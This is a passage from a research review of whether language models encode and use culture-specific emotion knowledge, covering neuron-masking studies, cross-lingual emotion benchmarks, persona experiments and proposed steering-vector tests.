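Yamamoto and colleagues' own method starts from English questions, so it can't mistake a Persian-language neuron for an Iranian one. They used BLEnD, a collection of questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, such as which snack is common among preschool children. Each neuron's score is

score = activation × change in the probability of the right answer per unit of activation

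This estimates how much less likely the right answer would be if the neuron were set to zero. They subtracted the neuron's score on a version with the answer choices but no question, which removes neurons that merely help with multiple choice. They used the term "culture-general" for the neurons that scored highest across all countries. These made up less than 1% of the total and were mostly in the early and middle layers, while the culture neurons that Namazifard and Galke found were mostly in the upper layers.

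To find the neurons, they used questions about food, work and sport. They then masked the neurons (set them to zero) and tested six models on other subjects, such as family and education. They also used a second set of questions about cultures (CulturalBench), a set on etiquette (NormAd), and ordinary tests of common sense and paraphrase recognition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after masking.

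| | BLEnD | CulturalBench | Etiquette | Common sense | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64 → 38 | 78 → 62 | 59 → 52 | 80 → 75 | 78 → 79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61 → 40 | 81 → 70 | 59 → 52 | 81 → 79 | 78 → 79 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66 → 36 | 77 → 57 | 57 → 49 | 82 → 75 | 80 → 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 → 32 | 71 → 37 | 48 → 38 | 77 → 52 | 74 → 69 |
| Phi-4 | 64 → 35 | 78 → 58 | 60 → 52 | 80 → 71 | 79 → 77 |
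| Falcon3 10B | 58 → 35 | 72 → 57 | 55 → 49 | 80 → 72 | 79 → 78 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 33 | 20 | 50 |

Masking the same number of random neurons lowered scores on each of these tests by less than four points on average. In most of the models, the culture-general neurons therefore matter much more for questions about cultures than for the ordinary tests. Llama is an exception. Its common-sense score fell by 25 points, almost as much as its BLEnD score, so its culture-general neurons seem to support general knowledge as well.

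These neurons also affect answers in other languages. When Yamamoto and colleagues asked Qwen3 14B open questions in each culture's own language, masking the neurons lowered accuracy from 48% to 36%, while masking random neurons lowered it to 46%. This is evidence against the idea that a model stores its cultural knowledge separately for each language.

They also looked for culture-specific neurons, which score higher for one country than for most others. Masking the Mexican neurons usually hurt answers about Mexico most. Among the 16 countries and regions, Mexico had an average rank of 1.2 for the size of the drop, and Spain was second at 3.8. Spain's rank could reflect shared culture, but Indonesia was close behind at 4.0, and masking the Spanish neurons affected answers about the United Kingdom more than those about Mexico. The link between Mexico and Spain could also come from language,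 even though the questions were in English, because models learn much of their information about both countries from Spanish text.

### Culture, or only names and facts

A neuron that helps with questions about Mexico might respond only to the word "Mexico". Yamamoto and colleagues tested for this with short passages whose answer is a country named in the text, such as where somebody went for an internship. Their method normally leaves out the neurons that matter most for this task. When they skipped that step, masking the selected neurons lowered accuracy on the passages from 100% to 0% in Llama and to 0.1% in Phi-4. With the step, accuracy stayed at 96% or higher in every model. A search for culture neurons without such a filter can therefore pick out neurons that the model needs just to handle country names.

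However, the filter doesn't cover the names of cities, dishes or football players. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons in Qwen2.5 7B tied to a single named person or thing, and finds the same neuron when the name is misspelled or appears in another language. A neuron that only helps the model recognise a name can therefore work across languages and be classed as independent of language.

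Yamamoto and colleagues' results for individual questions suggest that the neurons they identified mostly hold particular pieces of knowledge. The highest-scoring culture-general neuron in Gemma 3 12B helped with only 29% of the questions, and these were spread over different subjects and countries. The top neuron for Iran helped with 38% of the Iranian questions, but a neuron that made the model answer from an Iranian point of view should help with most of them. Masking the culture-specific neurons also had no clear pattern of effects on etiquette, which is closer to emotion than snacks are.

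An experiment from another area could help separate culture from topic. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) examined texts that apply an abstract pattern, such as a tipping point, to a particular field. Silencing the neurons for the pattern made the model lose the tipping point but keep the field, and silencing the neurons for the field did the reverse. Researchers could similarly silence a model's neurons for Mexico and its neurons for food in turn. If the neurons for Mexico hold more than facts about food, silencing them should change answers about Mexican families and leave answers about Italian food unchanged.

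### The nearest work on emotion

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have used these methods to look for culture neurons for emotions in a text model. The closest study, *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026), looked for neurons that respond to angry, fearful, happy, sad or neutral speech in four models. It searched separately in eight languages, each time keeping the most selective 0.5% of neurons.

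The sets for two languages shared few neurons. Their overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was mostly below 0.10. But two random sets, each containing 0.5% of the neurons, would have an overlap of about 0.0025 (0.005/1.995), so an overlap of 0.05 would be about 20 times chance. Neurons chosen by combining evidence from all eight languages also affected emotion recognition in four other languages. Zhao and colleagues estimate that between 41% and 70% of the variation in how the most selective neurons respond to emotions is specific to a language or its recordings.

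The study can't separate differences between languages from differences between collections of recordings, because each language came from a single collection. Some collections used actors and others used natural speech, and this difference explained which languages had similar patterns at least as well as how closely the languages are related did. The study also didn't cover complex emotions.

### Several cultures in one language

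To separate language from culture, researchers need data for the empty cells in the table, and the easiest place to start is a language with several cultures. For Spanish, they could collect passages about frustration from Mexico and Spain, from the same websites and on the same topics, and ask people in both countries to rate the words. Regional vocabulary would still differ. For example, *coraje* often means anger in Mexico but more often means courage in Spain. It would help researchers account for these differences if their baseline used only words that people in both countries rate alike.

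Researchers could test Soriano and Ogarkova's explanation for frustration directly by comparing English speakers in different countries. If English speakers treat frustration as a kind of anger because of individualism, the link between the two should be weaker in less individualistic countries, perhaps India or Nigeria. If the link is equally strong there, people probably learn it along with the word, whatever first caused it.

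Researchers would have to make sure that the model can identify where a passage comes from. In the study by Arif and colleagues, naming the United States changed the hidden states less than naming any other country, which suggests that the models default to an American setting. A model might therefore process a Nigerian's post that doesn't mention Nigeria as if it were American. Naming the country in the prompt would fix this but could introduce stereotypes, so it would be best to test the passages with and without the country named.

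### One culture in two languages

The other approach is to keep the culture the same and change the language, for example with posts in Hindi and English by people in India. Suppose that researchers manage to fill in the whole table for frustration and anger:

| (invented) | Americans | Mexicans |
|---|---|---|
| Writing in English | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Writing in Spanish | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Switching from English to Spanish lowers the similarity by 0.35 for Americans and 0.40 for Mexicans, so the average language effect is 0.375. The difference between Americans and Mexicans is 0.10 in English and 0.15 in Spanish, so the average culture effect is 0.125. Together they make up the original gap of 0.50, and language accounts for three-quarters of it.

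The two effects may not be additive. Ying and colleagues asked eight models about everyday life in several countries, in the local language and in English. Using the local language raised the average score by 8.8 points for China and 15.7 for Indonesia, but slightly lowered it for Iran. If the same is true of emotions, researchers should report all four cells as well as the averages. They also need to check who writes in each language, because Indians who post in English may be richer or more urban than those who post in Hindi.

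### Bilingual speakers as the human baseline

Testing bilingual people avoids that problem, because the same person can supply data in both languages. Researchers could ask Mexican Americans who grew up with both to rate how similar "frustration" and "anger" are in English, and how similar their translations are in Spanish, with the two sessions some weeks apart and in random order. If they rate the English pair as more alike, the reason can't be a difference between two groups. Comparing this gap with the gap between people who speak only English and people who speak only Spanish would show roughly how much of the second gap comes from the language.

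The estimate would probably be too low, since bilinguals may carry a word's meaning from one language to the other. Switching to Spanish may also make people think of their family rather than their office, so the language could evoke some of the culture, as it seems to do in models. But a multilingual model has also learned both languages, so bilinguals are arguably a fairer comparison for it than two groups of monolinguals. If a model distinguishes "frustration" from *frustración* less than monolinguals do but about as much as bilinguals do, it would be a mistake to conclude that English has distorted the model's Spanish.

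## Whether models use cultural emotion patterns in what they say

The fourth test of cultural knowledge is behaviour, because a model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can find in its hidden states. A model might distinguish "frustration" from *frustración* just as bilingual people do and still give users in Madrid and Chicago the same advice.

For ordinary facts, there are clear examples of knowledge that goes unused. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange", as an American would. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, where most are green, it answered "green". They then gave seven models questions with one American and one local answer, and measured, for Turkish and three other languages,

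gap = P(local answer | "I live in Turkey" + question in English) − P(local answer | question in Turkish)

The gap was 35 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 22 in the larger 27B version. Adding one local word to the question, such as the name of a dish, removed much of the gap. The models had the local knowledge but often didn't use it when the question's language was the only cue.

Conversely, a model could represent embarrassment identically in both languages and still answer as a Japanese person would, because it has read that praise embarrasses people in Japan. Behavioural studies show whether a model's answers fit a culture, but not what produces them.

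### One situation in seven languages

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, present CEDAR, a benchmark in which models name the emotion that a situation would cause. In one situation, you finish your urgent work early and secretly play games at your desk. The majority answer was amusement in six languages and embarrassment in Japanese. The team built the benchmark in four steps:

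1. GPT-4.5 turned descriptions of customs and social situations into about 42,000 short scenarios, and another model removed explicit emotion words.
2. Three models answered each scenario in every language while playing a native speaker. The team dropped scenarios on which all three disagreed within a language, and those whose majority answer was the same in every language.
3. From each group of similar scenarios, the team kept the one whose answers differed most in valence and arousal.
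4. At least five native speakers of each language chose one of 14 emotions, and their majority answer became the correct one.

This produced 1,166 text scenarios and 400 with images in each language, for a total of 10,962 items across all languages. Dai and colleagues tested 17 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the text scenarios for five of these models. The last row, calculated from the published label counts, is what a model would score by always answering "embarrassment".

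| | Arabic | Chinese | English | Hindi | Japanese | Spanish | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51 | 43 | 58 | 51 | 36 | 53 | 46 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 40 | 54 | 47 | 43 | 45 | 50 | 47 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48 | 43 | 55 | 49 | 37 | 53 | 38 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39 | 41 | 54 | 47 | 36 | 49 | 43 | 44 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 | 48 | 62 | 44 | 30 | 34 | 38 | 44 |
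| Always "embarrassment" | 19 | 21 | 14 | 13 | 28 | 16 | 12 | 18 |

Gemini's average was the highest of all 17 models. The paper reports it as 47.31%, although the seven scores average 48.45%. Claude had the best English score in the study, but in Japanese it barely beat the strategy of always answering "embarrassment". All 17 models chose embarrassment less often than native speakers did. Translation may be part of the reason. The Japanese option, 恥ずかしさ, also covers shame and shyness, so Japanese speakers may have had more occasions to choose it. CEDAR has no separate options for pride, shame or guilt.

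Most of the errors behind the 47% score may have little to do with how much models know about cultural differences. Dai and colleagues print ten text scenarios with the correct answers in all seven languages. A model that ignored culture and gave the most common of the seven answers for each scenario would get 50 of these 70 right, or 71%. Ten examples may not be typical, but they suggest that models often fail to predict what people feel in any culture.

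The selection of scenarios also affects the scores. Native speakers never saw situations for which the three models wrongly predicted that everyone would feel the same, so CEDAR leaves out the differences that models are most likely to miss. The selection also favoured scenarios where the selecting models' answers varied between languages. Where native speakers agreed across languages, some of those answers had to be wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped with the selection, so their scores may be too low.

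About four-fifths of the text items have a second emotion that a minority of native speakers chose. When Dai and colleagues accepted either answer, Claude scored 0.58 out of 1 in Japanese and 0.63 in English. They used a different measure for this test, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but the large gap between the two languages nearly disappears. Claude may often have picked the second most common Japanese answer.

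### Why Gemma did better in English

Dai and colleagues put the most emphasis on the effect of the prompt's language. On Japanese items with images, Gemma 3 27B scored 30% with Japanese prompts and 44% with English ones. On text items, it scored 36% and 43%. Dai and colleagues suggest that matching the prompt's language to the data's may amplify stereotypes, and that models may reason through English instead of using what they know about Japanese emotions.

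Gemma's other results suggest a simpler explanation, that it handles Japanese prompts less well in general. On text items, switching from English to Japanese prompts lowered its score by 7 points for the Japanese data and by 6 to 10 points for the other six languages, including 10 points for English. The drop on Japanese items is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to Japanese emotions. Gemma also scored higher on the Japanese text items with Arabic prompts than with English ones (46% against 43%), which doesn't fit the idea that it relies on English to understand them.

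### Results from newer models

Newer models do not clearly do better. *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models to choose, from nine options, which emotion a work of art would evoke in English, Chinese or Arabic speakers. Native speakers had already answered the same question. On average, 70–76% of them chose the majority emotion for their language, so a score in the seventies is about what to expect from a typical native speaker.

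| Percentage correct | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 42 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59 | 51 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59 | 51 | 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58 | 39 | 38 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained on this task | 67 | 77 | 62 |

Every model did best on English. Prompt language explained part of the difference in Qwen, since English prompts raised its score on Chinese viewers from 39% to 50%. But its score on Arabic viewers was 38% with both English and Arabic prompts.

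Chen and colleagues also gave Qwen notes on what certain objects, such as a full moon, tend to evoke in each culture. These notes raised its Chinese score from 39% to 64%. Randomly chosen notes raised it to 55%, about two-thirds of the gain, probably because they showed which emotions were common in the benchmark. Much of Qwen's difficulty therefore seems to have come from wrong estimates of how often Chinese viewers report each emotion.

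They also tested Qwen3.6-27B on the CEDAR items with images, where it scored 45% in English, 28% in Arabic and 14% in Chinese. The Chinese score is about half what the model would have got by always answering "contentment". A score this low suggests a problem with the prompt or answer format, in addition to any lack of cultural knowledge.

### Feelings that connect people and feelings that set them apart

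*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, April 2026) includes pride, shame and guilt, which CEDAR does not. It compared models with an earlier study of 598 people from the United States, Mexico and Chile. That study distinguished engaging emotions, which tie people to others (friendly feelings, closeness, guilt and shame), from disengaging emotions, which express a person's individuality (pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration). Participants rated how strongly they would express each emotion in four everyday situations, from 1 to 6. The Latin Americans rated engaging emotions higher, and the European Americans rated disengaging emotions higher.

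Six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, answered the same questions while playing a person from one of these groups. Each model answered every question 190 times, in Spanish for the Latin American personas. The results were:

- All six models rated engaging emotions higher for every group, which reverses the human pattern for European Americans.
- In every model except Qwen 3, the European American persona expressed engaging emotions more strongly than the Latin American ones did. In people it was the other way round.
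- Among positive emotions, both groups of people preferred engaging ones, and Latin Americans did so by a larger margin. Five models gave the larger margin to European Americans, and DeepSeek showed no clear difference.

The models matched the Latin American preference for engaging emotions, but a model that favors these emotions for everyone would match it too, so the match is weak evidence that they have learned anything about Latin America. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that this tendency in the models may come from training chatbots to please users, which rewards warmth. If so, the models' agreeable manner may mask cultural patterns in their hidden states.

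When the researchers asked the questions for Mexico and Chile in English, the models' answers came closer to the human results, mostly on overall expressiveness and on the preference among positive emotions. The participants had answered in Spanish, so this is another case where using the local language did not make the models match the local pattern better.

### When most people feel nothing

Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *CULEMO*, asked people in the United States, Mexico, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India 400 questions, such as how they would feel if they did not tip a waiter. They could answer joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt (which also covered shame) or neutral. Belay and colleagues tested 11 models against the majority answers.

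The countries differed most strikingly in how often people reported any emotion. The majority answer was "neutral" for 87% of the questions in Germany, compared with about half in the United States. Always answering "neutral" would therefore have scored 87% for Germany, but the best model score there was 72%, from the small model Ministral 8B. GPT-4 got only about half of the German answers right, presumably because it predicted emotions far more often than Germans said they would feel them.

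Belay and colleagues also tested whether telling a model that it lives in a particular country improves its answers. In English, this raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0 to 6 points, depending on the country. They report much larger gains in other languages, including 21 points for GPT-4 in Hindi, but their tables show its Hindi accuracy as 40% with the country and 41% without it. In six of the seven examples they print, GPT-4 gave the same answer for all six countries. For instance, it predicted anger at an arranged marriage for every country, although the majority answer was neutral in four of them.

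*Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey* (Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) found a similar lack of sensitivity to culture. It tested five models, now several generations old, on seven known differences between Japanese and American responses to situations that cause mixed feelings. Four of the models got as many differences backwards as right. The prompt's language also affected the answers more than a statement about where the participant came from.

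### Predicting a writer's own word

Majority answers to a short list of options are a crude measure of what people feel. *MASIVE* (2024) describes a test that instead hides the emotion word in Reddit posts where people describe their feelings, and asks a model to fill it in. The correct answer is the word the writer chose. The posts contain about 1,600 different emotion words in English and 1,000 in Spanish. Small models trained on this task did better than much larger general models. This suggests that the larger models did worse partly because they had less training on the task, and a test of cultural knowledge should not measure that.

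Deas and colleagues also asked models, in English and Spanish, to write a text that expresses a given emotion and to decide whether a word names an emotion. Models that did well on one task did not necessarily do well on another. A model might therefore recognise where a Spanish writer would use *avergonzado* (ashamed) but be bad at writing a story about a character who feels that way. CEDAR and CULEMO measure only recognition, so their results may not carry over to stories, advice or conversation.

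### Knowledge and stereotype

The study of social emotions also found that two models could state a cultural generalisation without applying it. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked the models directly whether a European American or a Latin American would express an emotion more strongly, Gemini chose the Latin American 86% of the time and DeepSeek 82%, in line with the human results. But when the two models played each person separately, they gave the European American the higher ratings.

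Applying a generalisation to everybody is also a mistake, because a small difference between averages leaves a lot of overlap between individuals. Suppose Latin Americans' ratings of an emotion average 4.5 and European Americans' average 4.0, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3. A randomly chosen Latin American would then have a higher rating than a randomly chosen European American only about 61% of the time. A model that gave every Latin American 4.5 and every European American 4.0 would get both averages right but would be wrong about who is more expressive in about 39% of such pairs.

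Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this variation within groups. They calculated the entropy H of the ratings, with the formula that Namazifard and Galke used for neurons, and converted it into an effective number of ratings,

N = exp(H)

N is 1 if everybody gives the same rating, 2 if half the people answer 4 and the other half 5, and 6 if all six ratings are equally common.

| Effective number of ratings | United States | Mexico | Chile |
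|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Models, on average | 2.79 | 3.30 | 3.23 |

The models' answers were much less varied than people's, and least varied for the United States. More random sampling raised N significantly in only two models, and one of them, Qwen 3, then matched the human patterns less well.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the human ratings came from hundreds of people with different ages, jobs and families, while a model received the same short description 190 times. Giving the model a different biography each time would show whether its answers vary realistically when its prompts differ.

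The other studies provide less evidence on this point. CULEMO scores models only against the majority answer, and so does CEDAR, except in the test that accepted two answers. Chen and colleagues report how much viewers disagreed about each artwork, but not whether the models predicted that disagreement.

Veselovsky and colleagues found a related problem in stories written by models, which became more alike and more stereotyped when the prompt named the user's country. For Gemma 2 9B, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.337 to 0.368. Naming the country is the most common remedy for answers that default to American culture, but it can make a model less accurate about individuals even as it improves accuracy about the group.

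### Exchanging the shame vectors

None of these studies connects what a model writes to its emotion representations. Ries and colleagues examined hidden states, while Dai and colleagues examined answers, mostly in different models. Even if a model passed both kinds of test, its answers might not depend on the pattern researchers found inside it.

A direct test would exchange emotion vectors between languages, as in the steering test for "frustration" and *frustración*, but in both directions. Researchers could add a shame vector from Japanese stories, and then one from English stories, while the model continues unfinished stories in each language. They would first ask people in Japan and the United States what the character would do next, such as apologise, hide or joke about it.

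If the cultural difference is in the vectors, the Japanese vector should make a character in an English story behave more as the Japanese participants predicted, and the English vector should have the opposite effect in a Japanese story. If the character's behaviour depends only on the language of the story, swapping the vectors should make no difference.

The effect might be small, because the two vectors would probably be very similar. If both have a length of 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.95, the length of the difference between them is

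√(2 − 2 × 0.95) = 0.32

Exchanging the Japanese and English vectors for an emotion changes only the difference between them, so researchers would need many stories to detect an effect. They should also subtract the average of all the Japanese emotion vectors from the Japanese vector, and do the same for English. Otherwise the Japanese vector might make the model write in Japanese or mention Japan. As a control, they could exchange the vectors for an emotion whose meaning hardly differs between the two languages, which should change the stories very little.

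Spanish would be easier to start with, because Kollareth and colleagues have already measured how *vergüenza* differs from "shame". The English vector should make a character feel guilty more often than the Spanish vector does in a story about an unnoticed theft, but the two should have similar effects in a story about an embarrassing failure.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test, although several experiments contain parts of it. The closest is by Veselovsky and colleagues, who computed vectors for cultures instead of emotions. They subtracted a model's hidden states for ordinary questions from those for the same questions with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" added. In Gemma 2 9B, adding these vectors to questions about cities raised the share of local answers from 43% to as much as 80%, compared with 100% when the prompt named the country. Vectors from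 English prompts also worked in other languages, and stories generated with the vectors were less stereotyped than those from prompts that named the country. The questions were about names, cities and customs, but researchers could apply the same vectors to CEDAR's scenarios and check whether the predicted emotions move closer to the native speakers' answers.

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an exchange of vectors, but the vectors represented languages and the tasks were maths problems. Accuracy averaged 65.9% with a language's own vector, 63.6% with the most similar language's vector, 62.1% with the least similar language's vector, and 62.4% with a random vector. A test of shame would also need a random vector as a control. Vectors that represent only a language seem to contain little usable cultural knowledge. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*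 (2026), adding them improved answers to cultural questions by at most 1.5 percentage points, and some settings made the answers worse.

Other studies steer models across languages but don't compare a culture's own vector with another's. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applied vectors for figures of speech from one language in another, which raised the average success rate from 12.1% to 20.4%. It also measured separately how well each language works as a source of vectors and as a target, which would be useful to do for emotions. Laurent and colleagues studied sentiment, which is closer to emotion, and compared vectors from English words alone with vectors from several languages. In Gemma 3, the multilingual vectors worked better in languages with little training text.

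A preliminary observation suggests that emotion vectors can encode more than a translated word for the emotion. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Qwen 2.5 towards desperation made Chinese words for searching and fumbling appear in its output, rather than the Chinese word for "desperate". If steering with a shame vector from Japanese text also makes a model describe behaviour, researchers could compare that behaviour with what Japanese speakers say an ashamed person would do.
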